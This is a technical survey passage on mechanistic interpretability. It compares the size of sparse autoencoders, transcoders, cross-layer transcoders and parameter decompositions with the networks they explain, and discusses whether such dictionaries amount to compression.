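If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters needed to compute m′ features grows at least as fast as m′ log m′. A network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has on the order of n² parameters, so it can compute at most O(n²/log n) features.

The bound still holds if the network gets a fixed share of the test inputs wrong, as long as that share is below one half. The proof then uses only output orders that differ from each other on many inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. But the bound weakens if the network only has to compute the right set of ANDs, in any order. The minimum can then fall to O(m′) bits, which raises the ceiling to O(n²).

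Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the upper limit. It works when no input feeds very many ANDs. Each AND has a random set of neurons that receive both of its inputs. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so one active input brings it to 0 and two bring it to 1. Averaging over the set gives the AND's output. The sets overlap a little, but a thresholding step removes the interference. With at most two active inputs, such networks can compute on the order of n²/log² n ANDs without error.

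In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the input features. A neuron activates when at least two of its features are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives approximately the AND of that pair. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about √m neurons are enough for all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of m features, so n neurons can compute on the order of n⁴ ANDs.

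This is far above Adler and Shavit's ceiling, but Shi and colleagues explain why the results do not conflict. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any selection of ANDs in any order, whereas computing every pair is one fixed task, so the parameters do not have to record which ANDs to compute. For circuits with many layers, each building on the last, Hänni and colleagues' construction reaches on the order of n^1.5 features per layer.

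### Why a list of features can be larger than the network

If a network has as many features as Adler and Shavit's ceiling allows, a dictionary that lists each feature as a direction of n numbers contains n³/log n numbers, while the network has n² parameters. The right-hand column of this table shows a calculation for a million ANDs, assuming that the network is a single square matrix and that each parameter holds 3.6 bits, the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured.

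| | In general | One million ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| Features | n²/log n | 1,000,000 |
| Parameters in the network | n² | 5.1 million |
| Neurons | n | 2,270 |
| Numbers in the list | n³/log n | 2.27 billion |
| List divided by network | n/log n | 440 |

No known construction reaches the factor of n/log n. The one that Adler and Shavit describe reaches n/log² n. Both factors grow with the width n. When n doubles from 4,096 to 8,192, n/log n is multiplied by 1.85 and n/log² n by 1.70. A dictionary could therefore be many times larger than a wide network even if every entry were a real feature.

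The ceiling gives no reason to call existing dictionaries too wide. If we ignore unknown constants and use base-2 logarithms, n/log n is 80 at GPT-2's width of 768, and the GPT-2 CLT has 32 latents per dimension. At Gemma 3 27B's width of 5,376, n/log n is 434, and the widest full set of transcoders for that model has 49 latents per dimension. Either width could still be wrong, because the ceiling doesn't measure how many features a particular network has.

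The same theory shows that the weights are a much shorter description, since they define all the features with n² numbers. A wiring list, which names the two inputs of each AND, would also be short. With 10,000 input features, each AND takes 2 × 13.3 ≈ 27 bits, so a million ANDs take 27 million bits, not far above the minimum of 18.5 million. Writing the same AND as a direction takes 2,270 numbers. Most of the dictionary's length in this example therefore comes from writing features as vectors, much more than from the number of features. The contrast is even greater for Hänni and colleagues' task, where "the AND of every pair" describes all the features in a few words.

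### How far this applies to language models

Hänni and colleagues note that some real features probably take many values rather than being simply present or absent, and they consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse. Their results also ignore factors that can be enormous in practice. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸ m, which appears in one version of the result, is about 25 billion for a million input features.

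Adler and Shavit's construction depends heavily on sparsity. With v active inputs, the number of neurons it needs grows by a factor of about v·2^v, which is 8 for two inputs and 10,240 for ten. The SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 has 65 active latents per token, which makes the factor about 2 × 10²¹. The ceiling still applies because it does not depend on v, but nobody knows how close a network can get to it with that many active features.

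The ceiling also concerns all the functions that an architecture must be able to compute, whereas a language model is one trained function. To connect the two, Adler and Shavit suggest that if training on different shuffles of an r-word text always gave clearly different functions, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits. They do not attempt a proof, and the premise cannot hold for very large training sets. For a trillion words, the formula gives about 40 trillion bits, while 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each hold only 0.13 trillion. Many different shuffles must therefore produce the same function in a model of that size.

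It is also uncertain how often training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. The network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested it was computing more features than it had neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to unintended mixing of the inputs in the training target, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later got 50 neurons to handle all 100 inputs without mixing, but only by penalising large errors more heavily than the usual squared error does.

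Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights already makes the AND of every pair of input features readable. Researchers can therefore find features in a network's activations that the network never uses. A latent can describe the activations correctly and still be unnecessary for explaining what the network does, so they advise caution about how many SAE features models actually use.

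### Dead, inert and duplicate latents

Dead latents, which never activate, are the easiest waste to find. Deleting one changes nothing, but identifying one takes a lot of text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* counts a latent as alive if it activates at least once per million tokens. A latent for something that occurs once per million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not activating in a million-token sample, so a short sample can make live latents look dead.

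In a CLT, the number of parameters a dead latent wastes depends on its layer. A first-layer latent in the GPT-2 CLT has one reading direction and 12 writing directions, or 9,984 parameters. A last-layer latent has one of each, or 1,536 parameters. The percentage of dead latents can therefore differ a good deal from the percentage of wasted parameters.

Other latents are active but describe something that has no effect. Braun and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found that an SAE used 593 latents for the direction in which the activations varied most at one place in a network. Replacing the activations' values along that direction with values from other inputs had no effect on the network's behaviour after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the network's output used only two latents for that direction. The other 591 help to describe the activations but add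 nothing to an explanation of the output, so whether they are waste depends on the dictionary's purpose.

Duplicates can occur at different layers. When McDougall and colleagues first joined single-layer dictionaries to initialise multi-layer ones, the result had latents at several layers for more or less the same concept. They then went through the layers from the earliest, and for each latent they kept, they excluded the later latents whose reading directions best matched its writing direction. This makes room for other concepts, but it could also exclude a real step in a computation, because a Copenhagen latent that activates a later Denmark latent would also have a writing direction that matches the later one's reading direction.

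*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites two signs of redundancy within a single dictionary. Many latents have similar directions, and a second, smaller SAE can partly rebuild those directions from a shared set. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained such an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that it had 2,304 latents, used about four for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance.

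The original directions contain 37.7 million numbers. The meta-SAE's directions, plus four values and four indices for each original latent, come to about 2.2 million, or 17 times fewer. But the meta-SAE misses 45% of the variance, which is too much for it to replace the original directions. The test therefore shows that the directions share structure, but not that the dictionary could be 17 times smaller.

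Overlap between directions can also come from the network itself. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found more cross-talk between latents in published dictionaries than in random ones of the same shape. The excess almost disappeared in dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model, so it reflects something the model learned in training.

### When an extra latent pays for itself

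Feature splitting is harder to judge. *Attribution-Guided Distillation* gives the example of a latent for punctuation that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. The narrower latents may reflect a distinction that matters to the network, or they may only lower the training penalty.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose using description length to tell necessary size from waste, and illustrate this with two features, A and B. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature and activate both latents when both features are present. A split dictionary has three latents, for A without B, B without A, and both together. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well.

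Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens and occur together on a share q of all tokens. L0 is 0.2 with two latents and 0.2 − q with three, because one latent fires instead of two when A and B occur together. The split dictionary therefore scores better on L0 if the features ever coincide.

It does not always take fewer bits. Recording whether a latent with activation probability p is active takes an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Two latents take 2H(0.1) bits per token, and three take 2H(0.1 − q) + H(q). The table gives the results.

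| Tokens with both features, q | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2% | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 2.5% | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens, and the third latent lowers L0 but makes the code longer. The break-even point is just under 2.5% of tokens, or about a quarter of the tokens with A. Above that rate, the third latent shortens the code.

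These figures leave out the decoder. In a dictionary for GPT-2, storing the third latent's direction takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number. At q = 5%, the latent saves 0.079 bits per token, so the total savings exceed this storage after about 78,000 tokens, but at q = 1% they never do.

The comparison also depends on encoding each latent separately. A joint code for all the latents would be equally long for both dictionaries, because both distinguish the same four cases. Separate codes make sense for readers who want to understand latents one at a time, but a shorter code does not show that the network treats "A and B" as a unit.

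### Splitting in trained dictionaries

Training for low error and few active latents can reward splitting features even when the data contain no finer ones. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2025) used data with only two features, made up of two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined penalty for error and activity than the best possible dictionary with two, for every penalty weight they tried up to about 7.

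*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looks for splitting in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It compares per-layer and cross-layer transcoders at dictionary sizes of 4,000 and 32,000 latents. The number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, so counting dead latents would have revealed little waste.

The paper then compares the latents' writing directions, counting two latents as a match if their cosine similarity is above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer dictionary, 57.0% of live latents had more than one match in the larger one. Two random directions in the model's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so chance does not explain this result. Cross-layer transcoders also showed substantial splitting.

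By contrast, the paper also splits the network's own weight matrices into rank-one pieces called parameter subcomponents. As the number available rose eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with roughly constant accuracy and sparsity. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest. A decomposition therefore does not have to use more parts when more are available. This does not mean that the network has about 7,000 mechanisms, since the paper counts 9,972 subcomponents in its main decomposition with a different threshold for being in use.

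The 57.0% is the share of the small dictionary's latents that have several relatives in the large one, so it doesn't measure what share of the large dictionary's latents are unnecessary. Two latents with similar writing directions may also respond to different inputs, and that difference may matter to the network.

Wider dictionaries can also contain information that narrower ones miss. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Leask and colleagues moved latents from a large SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE improved its reconstructions, and adding all of them reduced the mean squared error by about 10%. So some of the extra width was useful, at least for describing activations.

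Another way to check for waste is to retrain the dictionary from a different random start and see which latents reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), also covered in Shi and colleagues' survey, found that the latents that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupy much the same subspaces in each run. These unstable latents may therefore represent real information along arbitrary directions, so deleting them all could lose information that a smaller set of directions would keep.

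By this standard, transcoders do better than parameter subcomponents. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the average similarity between each latent and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for CLTs, when trained in the usual way. It was about 0.5 for the vectors that make up the subcomponents. So a decomposition that avoids splitting can still be less reproducible than one that splits.

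A more direct test would be to change latents that look like splits one at a time and see whether they affect the network differently. Makelov and colleagues found a good candidate for this test in GPT-2, where at least ten latents together represent one binary property, the position of a name in a sentence. Most of these latents respond to separate small sets of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues found no study that establishes whether they have distinct roles.

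## How to make the dictionary smaller

Deleting dead and duplicate latents would shrink a dictionary somewhat, but the design usually matters more. In the Llama CLT, 79% of the parameters specify what latents write to layers after their own. The table gives the sizes of other designs with the same 16 layers and 65,536 latents per layer. For comparison, Llama's MLP layers have 805 million parameters.

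| Design | Parameters | Ratio to MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| CLT over all 16 layers | 20.4 billion | 25 |
| Four separate CLTs of four layers each | 7.5 billion | 9.3 |
| CLT whose latents share layer-to-layer maps | 4.8 billion | 6.0 |
| Per-layer transcoders with skip connections | 4.4 billion | 5.4 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 4.3 billion | 5.3 |

These designs would not work equally well with the same number of latents, so a fair comparison has to account for how many latents each one needs.

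### Per-layer or cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of latents, CLTs for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token more often, had lower reconstruction error at a given L0, and produced attribution graphs with shorter paths. CLTs also scored higher on two tests of interpretability. In the first, called a sort test, Claude is given texts that activate each of two latents and has to decide which latent a new text belongs to. In the second, Claude is given two prompts that differ in one respect and has to guess which of them activated a given latent.

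With equal numbers of latents, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is five times as large as a set of per-layer transcoders, since its latents have ten directions on average and a per-layer latent has two. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared the two using the same amount of training compute. CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. They say this is because a CLT needs far fewer latents in total to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each latent requires.

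In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which have 14 directions between them. A single CLT latent at the first of the 17 layers has 18, so replacing the whole chain with one would make the graph shorter but the dictionary slightly larger. A first-layer latent saves parameters only if it replaces at least ten per-layer latents. The threshold is lower for latents in later layers, which have fewer writing directions.

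Dictionaries trained with the same compute can also differ in size. Training compute depends on the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of latents. If they did the same for per-layer transcoders, a CLT with 2 million latents would take about as much compute to train as per-layer transcoders with 4.5 million, which would see 2.2 times as many tokens. The CLT would have 20 million × d parameters and the transcoders 9 million × d. Under that assumption, a CLT that only matches the transcoders at equal compute needs more than twice as many parameters for the same performance.

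Ameisen and colleagues wanted to know whether cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are a good use of computing time, and the comparison supports that they are. It gives little reason to expect a smaller dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues add that per-layer transcoders, or even the MLP's own neurons, can still produce useful graphs.

Per-layer transcoders also avoid a CLT's tendency to skip steps of the computation. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network and reports that the two kinds of dictionary sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour in real language models. The paper calls this evidence, which came from a one-week project, preliminary, but it does mean that the choice between the two designs can change the explanation as well as its size.

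### Shorter ranges, shared maps and skip connections

A dictionary can cover a few layers instead of one or all of them. Splitting the Llama CLT into four blocks of four layers reduces its 152 matrices to 56, but shortens the range over which a latent can write. The crosscoder article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, explains that if a latent computed at layer 1 affects another through what it writes at layer 10, a researcher can attribute the effect to layer 1 directly, without following the same feature through every layer between. With blocks of four layers, that connection would pass through at least two intermediate latents. The advantage of the shorter range is that a latent could skip at most three layers of the network's computation.

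Ameisen and colleagues suggest a larger saving that they did not test. Each latent could have a single writing direction, and all latents at a layer could share one learned linear map for each later layer. The map would convert a latent's direction into what the latent writes at the later layer. Each map has d² parameters, so the 120 maps for Llama-3.2-1B would add 0.5 billion parameters and replace 16.1 billion parameters of separate writing directions. The same change would reduce the GPT-2 CLT from 1.70 billion parameters to 0.49 billion.

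Shared linear maps would give each latent less freedom in what it writes to later layers. The GPT-2 CLT has 24,576 latents per layer in a stream of 768 dimensions, and a linear map is fixed once its effect on 768 independent directions is known. The later outputs of all the other latents would follow from those. At present, some CLT latents write mainly to one or a few layers while others write strongly through to the last layer, and two latents with similar first directions can differ in this way. Shared maps would force them to behave alike. Whether that would matter much is an open question, but testing it seems to require little compute.

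Skip connections add parameters in the hope of needing fewer latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that, in models of up to 2 billion parameters, a skip connection brought the transcoder's output closer to the MLP's without lowering interpretability scores. The skip matrix has as many parameters as d/2 latents, or 1,152 latents for Gemma 2 2B, so adding it makes the dictionary smaller if researchers can then remove more latents than that without losing accuracy.

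One dense matrix handles the linear part of the layer, so no latent describes that part. A graph shows its effect only as a direct connection between earlier and later nodes.

The simplest way to make a dictionary smaller is to train it with fewer latents. This is why the 16,384-latent skip transcoders for Gemma 3 27B are smaller than the MLPs they replace. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error in their graphs to dictionaries too small to have a latent for every concept the model may represent. They also found that adding latents improves completeness and replacement scores by large but diminishing amounts, so the last doubling of a wide dictionary probably improves these scores the least.

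### Saving computation without saving parameters

Sparse kernels, which are programs that skip inactive latents, can change which design takes less compute to train without changing the size of either. They help CLTs most because a CLT's extra computation is all in the decoder, where the kernels can skip most latents.

Ameisen and colleagues did not use sparse kernels, so their comparison at fixed compute makes CLTs look worse than they could. Their training method also adjusts some inactive latents, which sparse kernels would skip. They think skipping them may not matter, but did not test this. Sparse kernels would reduce only the arithmetic, so communication would take up a larger share of training time. In their set-up, a CLT sends more data between processors, by a factor of about the number of layers in the network.

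### Splitting the network's own weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights a network already has, whereas a transcoder learns new weights that imitate an MLP. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, introduces a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

1. VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder. A subcomponent consists of two vectors, one that reads from the matrix's input and one that writes to its output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. The remainder is whatever the subcomponents miss, so the total is always exactly W.
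2. An auxiliary network looks at the activations entering all the matrices and gives each subcomponent an importance, g, between 0 and 1 at each token.
3. VPD runs the original network with each subcomponent multiplied by g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere between. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
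4. Some runs use random values of r. In others, an optimiser searches for the values that change the network's output the most. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the auxiliary network so that the output stays close to the original in both cases.
5. Penalties push the importances towards zero, with a slightly heavier charge for subcomponents that are important often, and push the remainder towards zero.

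VPD uses an adversarial search because important parts of a network can look unimportant when they are removed together. Suppose one subcomponent raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only removed them together could classify both as unimportant. The search would find that removing just one changes the score, and VPD would have to count both as important.

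The same test rules out a decomposition that memorises its data by making up one piece of the weights for each input. On its own, each piece would give the right output for its input, but VPD can switch on any of the other pieces at the same time, which would make the output wrong.

A search that could tune r separately for each input would be too strict. Circuits in superposition add a little noise even when the network is not using them, and this noise normally cancels out. The search could keep the positive noise and remove the negative, which would make unused circuits look important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the same values of r for every text in a batch during evaluation.

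### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the same four-layer model they used to test for feature splitting. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding table. The researchers split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average token used 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of the live ones.

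The next table gives the network's loss on new text with different sets of subcomponents switched on. To make the loss easier to judge, the last column gives the share of total training compute the original network had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
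| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the subcomponents reproduce nearly the whole network, but the 205 used on a token give something closer to a much less trained one. The SAE with 16 million latents that OpenAI researchers trained on GPT-4 scores 10% on the same measure, and it replaces the activations at only one layer. The comparison is rough because the two networks are so different.

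The adversarial test is also only partly met. The KL divergence from the original network's predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful values of r, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal.

Stricter testing makes explanations of single prompts longer. For a prompt in which the network has to close an angle bracket, Bushnaq and colleagues found a graph of 14 subcomponents that predicts the bracket correctly when all other subcomponents are turned off, but fails completely under adversarial testing. A graph they pruned using the adversarial test, for the same bracket two tokens earlier, has 162 subcomponents.

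### How large the decomposition is

A subcomponent of an m × n matrix has m + n numbers, and the matrix has mn. For one of this network's 768 × 3,072 MLP matrices, a decomposition with more than 614 subcomponents is larger than the matrix. This table gives the sizes for one layer.

| Matrix | Subcomponents | Numbers in each | Total | Original matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, first | 3,072 | 3,840 | 11.8 million | 2.4 million |
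| MLP, second | 3,584 | 3,840 | 13.8 million | 2.4 million |
| Query | 512 | 1,536 | 0.8 million | 0.6 million |
| Key | 512 | 1,536 | 0.8 million | 0.6 million |
| Value | 1,024 | 1,536 | 1.6 million | 0.6 million |
| Attention output | 1,024 | 1,536 | 1.6 million | 0.6 million |
| Whole layer | 9,728 | | 30.3 million | 7.1 million |

The four layers add up to 121 million numbers, 4.3 times the 28.3 million in the original matrices. Most of the 121 million are unused. The 9,972 live subcomponents would have 15 million numbers if they all belonged to attention matrices, and 38 million if they all belonged to MLPs.

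The limits are a little tighter than that. A layer has only 3,072 attention subcomponents in total, so some of the live ones in the first and last layers must belong to MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues also give exact counts for the second layer, where 386 of the 848 live subcomponents are in attention matrices. Given these facts, the live part must have between 19 and 37 million numbers, or 0.7 to 1.3 times as many as the network. The live part of the second layer has 2.4 million, a third as many as the original layer.

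That is far below the ratios for CLTs, and it covers attention as well as the MLPs. For the same network, a CLT with 32,000 latents per layer would have 344 million parameters and cover only the MLPs.

The auxiliary network changes the size comparison. It is a transformer with eight layers and a width of 2,048.

| Part of the auxiliary network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Input, from 27,648 activations | 57 million |
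| Eight transformer layers | 403 million |
| Output, to 38,912 importances | 80 million |
| Total | 539 million |

This is 19 times the size of the matrices it helps to explain and eight times the size of the whole model. It does the same job as an SAE's encoder, so a description of a fixed set of texts can leave it out, but a description that has to work on new text needs some way to find the important subcomponents.

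The graphs for single prompts still depend on the auxiliary network, although one could in principle search for the importances directly, because importance depends on what can be removed. To make a graph, Bushnaq and colleagues start from the importances the auxiliary network gives and reduce them further, and any subcomponent it gave an importance of zero stays at zero. A parameter count for explaining new prompts should therefore include the auxiliary network, which makes it at least 558 million, about 20 times the count for the network being explained.

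VPD also takes a lot of computation. It trained on 13.1 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the original model, but by the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, training the auxiliary network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model.

### How VPD compares with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and CLTs by replacing all four MLP layers with each method's version and measuring how much the loss rose. Subcomponents, transcoder latents and CLT latents are different kinds of object, so they counted activity in three ways: active units in each module, active units that contribute to each MLP's output, and active parameters. VPD had the smallest rise in loss for a given amount of activity on all three measures.

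The comparison has two weaknesses. VPD was trained on 26 times as many tokens as the transcoders. It was also trained to preserve the network's final output, while the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's overall lead disappeared.

Per-layer transcoders trained on the original network's activations did much worse when their inputs contained the errors of earlier transcoders. On original activations, they raised the loss by only 0.18 to 0.23, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. With the earlier errors included, they raised it by 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD's increase stayed in the same range. Bushnaq and colleagues take this to mean that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of learning what each MLP does.

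VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinarily trained transcoders on a test of interpretability, once Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. The test gave a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was inactive, and the model had to pick out the inactive one.

VPD's clearest advantage is in attention, which transcoders leave out. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Removing their interaction destroys this behaviour in every head that had it, so the decomposition uses two subcomponents to describe something the network spreads over several heads.

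### Parameter decomposition in larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) brings parameter decomposition to larger models. It replaces VPD's large auxiliary network with a sparse encoder, like that of an SAE, in which each latent switches one rank-one component of a matrix on or off. Training also checks the result at the matrix's output, so the learning signal does not have to travel back through all the later layers.

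Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a special case of this scheme. Apart from a bias, an active transcoder latent does the same thing as an active rank-one component. The only other difference is that a transcoder uses one direction both to determine whether a latent is active and to set its value. Cao and colleagues use separate directions for these, so each of their components needs three vectors, compared with two for a transcoder latent.

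The main comparison uses one decomposed matrix from each of three models, with an average of 32 components active per token. The sizes here are calculated from the models' dimensions and exclude the encoders.

| Matrix | Components | Numbers in the components | Ratio to the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first MLP matrix of layer 0 | 24,576 | 94 million | 40 |
| Gemma 2 2B, last MLP matrix of layer 13 | 36,864 | 425 million | 20 |
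| Qwen3-8B, attention output of layer 17 | 36,864 | 302 million | 18 |

The encoder for the Qwen3-8B matrix adds 151 million parameters, which raises its ratio to 27. So this method scales better than VPD, but its components have far more parameters than the weights they describe, with ratios in the range of the CLTs above.

It also drops one of VPD's main conditions, that the components add up to the original matrix. Cao and colleagues tried the training terms that make the components meet this condition and remain separately removable, found that these had mixed or negative effects, and left them out. Their components only have to reproduce what the matrix does to typical activations, which makes the method more like a transcoder than its name suggests.

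On the Gemma matrix, the new method's components scored 0.62 on a test of finding the intruder, while VPD's scored 0.20, the same as guessing. Pairs of VPD components also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for the new method. VPD's low score may mean that it does not work at this scale, or that it needed more tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that three or more of its settings usually need careful adjustment for each new model.

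### Networks built to be explained

Another option is to make the network itself easier to read, which removes the need for a separate dictionary. In a weight-sparse network, training keeps most weights at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to follow. The size ratio is 1 by definition because the explanation uses the network's own parts.

Counting only the nonzero weights would understate the size of such a network, because a description also has to record their positions. If 1% of a billion possible weights are nonzero, each position takes about 8 bits. If each value also takes 8 bits, recording the positions doubles the length of the description.

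This approach shifts the extra computation to training, because a network with few connections per neuron generally has to be much wider to perform as well as an ordinary one, and current hardware multiplies full matrices far more efficiently than scattered entries. It also explains a newly trained network, so anyone who wants to understand an existing model still needs a way to relate the two.

Making only the attention sparse is easier to apply to an existing model. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes additional training that removes more than 99.5% of the attention connections between tokens in models of up to 7 billion parameters, without hurting their performance on pretraining data. Circuits for particular tasks then needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections. But the weights stay dense and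 the study still uses CLTs to draw its attribution graphs, so the explanation of a prompt gets shorter while the dictionary stays the same size.

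## How to judge whether a larger explanation is compression

Even the smallest design with the Llama CLT's number of latents has five times as many parameters as the MLP layers it replaces. In the comments on Lee Sharkey's research agenda, Sharkey and the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner discussed whether a description this large can still compress something.

### What Jenner and Sharkey agreed on

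Sharkey (2024) argued in *Sparsify* that an SAE's sparsity penalty shortens the description of a network because it leaves fewer latents active on each input. Jenner objected that SAEs bring more latents and a higher loss, and that anyone who accepts the loss could train a smaller model instead.

When Sharkey replied that he meant a description of the network together with a dataset, Jenner summarised this position in four statements, and Sharkey accepted all of them:

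- An SAE is not itself a description of the network together with a dataset.
- As a description of the network alone, an SAE is longer than a plain description in terms of neurons.
- Once a network has been split into parts, one can describe its behaviour on a dataset by listing the parts active on each sample and then compressing the list.
- SAEs are supposed to make this description especially short because training keeps the number of active parts low.

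So neither of them thought that a dictionary compresses the weights. Sharkey added only that he meant mathematical descriptions, which specify the objects that make up the network, rather than semantic ones, which are verbal accounts of what each object does.

Jenner's remaining difficulty was that much of the argument depended on the words "parts", "active" and "compress", which were undefined. The choice of parts alone can change the result completely. In Sharkey's example, one can describe a network by its neurons or by its polytopes, the regions of input space within which it acts as a single linear map. There are roughly exponentially more polytopes than neurons, but each input falls in only one, so a list of active polytopes would have one entry per input and still be a terrible explanation.

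The word "compress" matters because a list of the parts active on each input grows with the dataset, whatever the parts are. If each data point has its own latent, the dictionary grows too. An ordinary dictionary can stop growing once new combinations of its existing latents can represent new inputs.

Jenner suggested three ways to make the claim precise. The first was to measure the length of the shortest program that approximately outputs the network and its behaviour on the data, but he expected other programs to beat SAEs easily. The second was to count the parameters in a fixed graph of linear maps, though such a graph might not describe the dataset at all. The third, which he thought was the best, was to count the connections in an arithmetic circuit that approximates the network on the dataset. He doubted that SAEs would beat the original network even by that measure. The Llama CLT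 does not, because its encoders use 2.1 billion connections on every token, compared with 805 million in the MLP layers.

Ayonrinde and colleagues, including Sharkey, later defined all three words precisely, using their code for the active latents. However, that code describes only a network's activations, not how the network computes one set of activations from another.

### Training a smaller model instead

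Jenner's smaller model is a serious alternative, and *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to measure it. With the paper's SAE inserted at one layer, GPT-4 has the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the rise in loss from using its reconstruction with the rise from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

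Under the usual scaling rules, developers increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third (1/√10) of the parameters. Someone who accepts the higher loss could therefore send a model about a third the size of GPT-4, while someone using the SAE must send the dictionary and the rest of GPT-4.

Another commenter on *Sparsify* was willing to bet that mildly improved SAEs would not yield succinct, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of a component's training compute. The newer figures in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* do not refute his prediction. Its decomposition of a small language model recovers 82% of training compute when every subcomponent is switched on, but 12% when only the subcomponents that matter on each token are switched on.

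Sharkey replied to Jenner that a smaller network with the same performance would presumably do more computation in superposition, so a description of its behaviour on the data would be about as long as one for the larger network. This is reasonable if the two networks perform equally well, but Jenner was talking about a network that performs worse.

A better answer is that the smaller model is a different network. It can match the average loss of GPT-4 with the SAE while making different mistakes, and its activations reveal nothing about how GPT-4 reached a particular prediction. Jenner's objection therefore succeeds if the aim is to use as few bits as possible to describe how well a network predicts text, but it has much less force if the aim is to describe how that network works.

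### How large is a network together with its data?

One commenter thought the training set was larger than the network by only a constant factor, and suggested perhaps 20 tokens per parameter. Sharkey instead multiplied the size of the training set by the size of the network.

Llama-3.2-1B has 1.24 billion parameters, so 20 tokens per parameter would make about 25 billion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives 3 × 10¹⁹ interactions between weights and tokens. Very little of this is independent information, because anyone who has the weights and the text can compute all the interactions. The weights take up 10 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter, and the text takes up about 420 billion at 17 bits per token.

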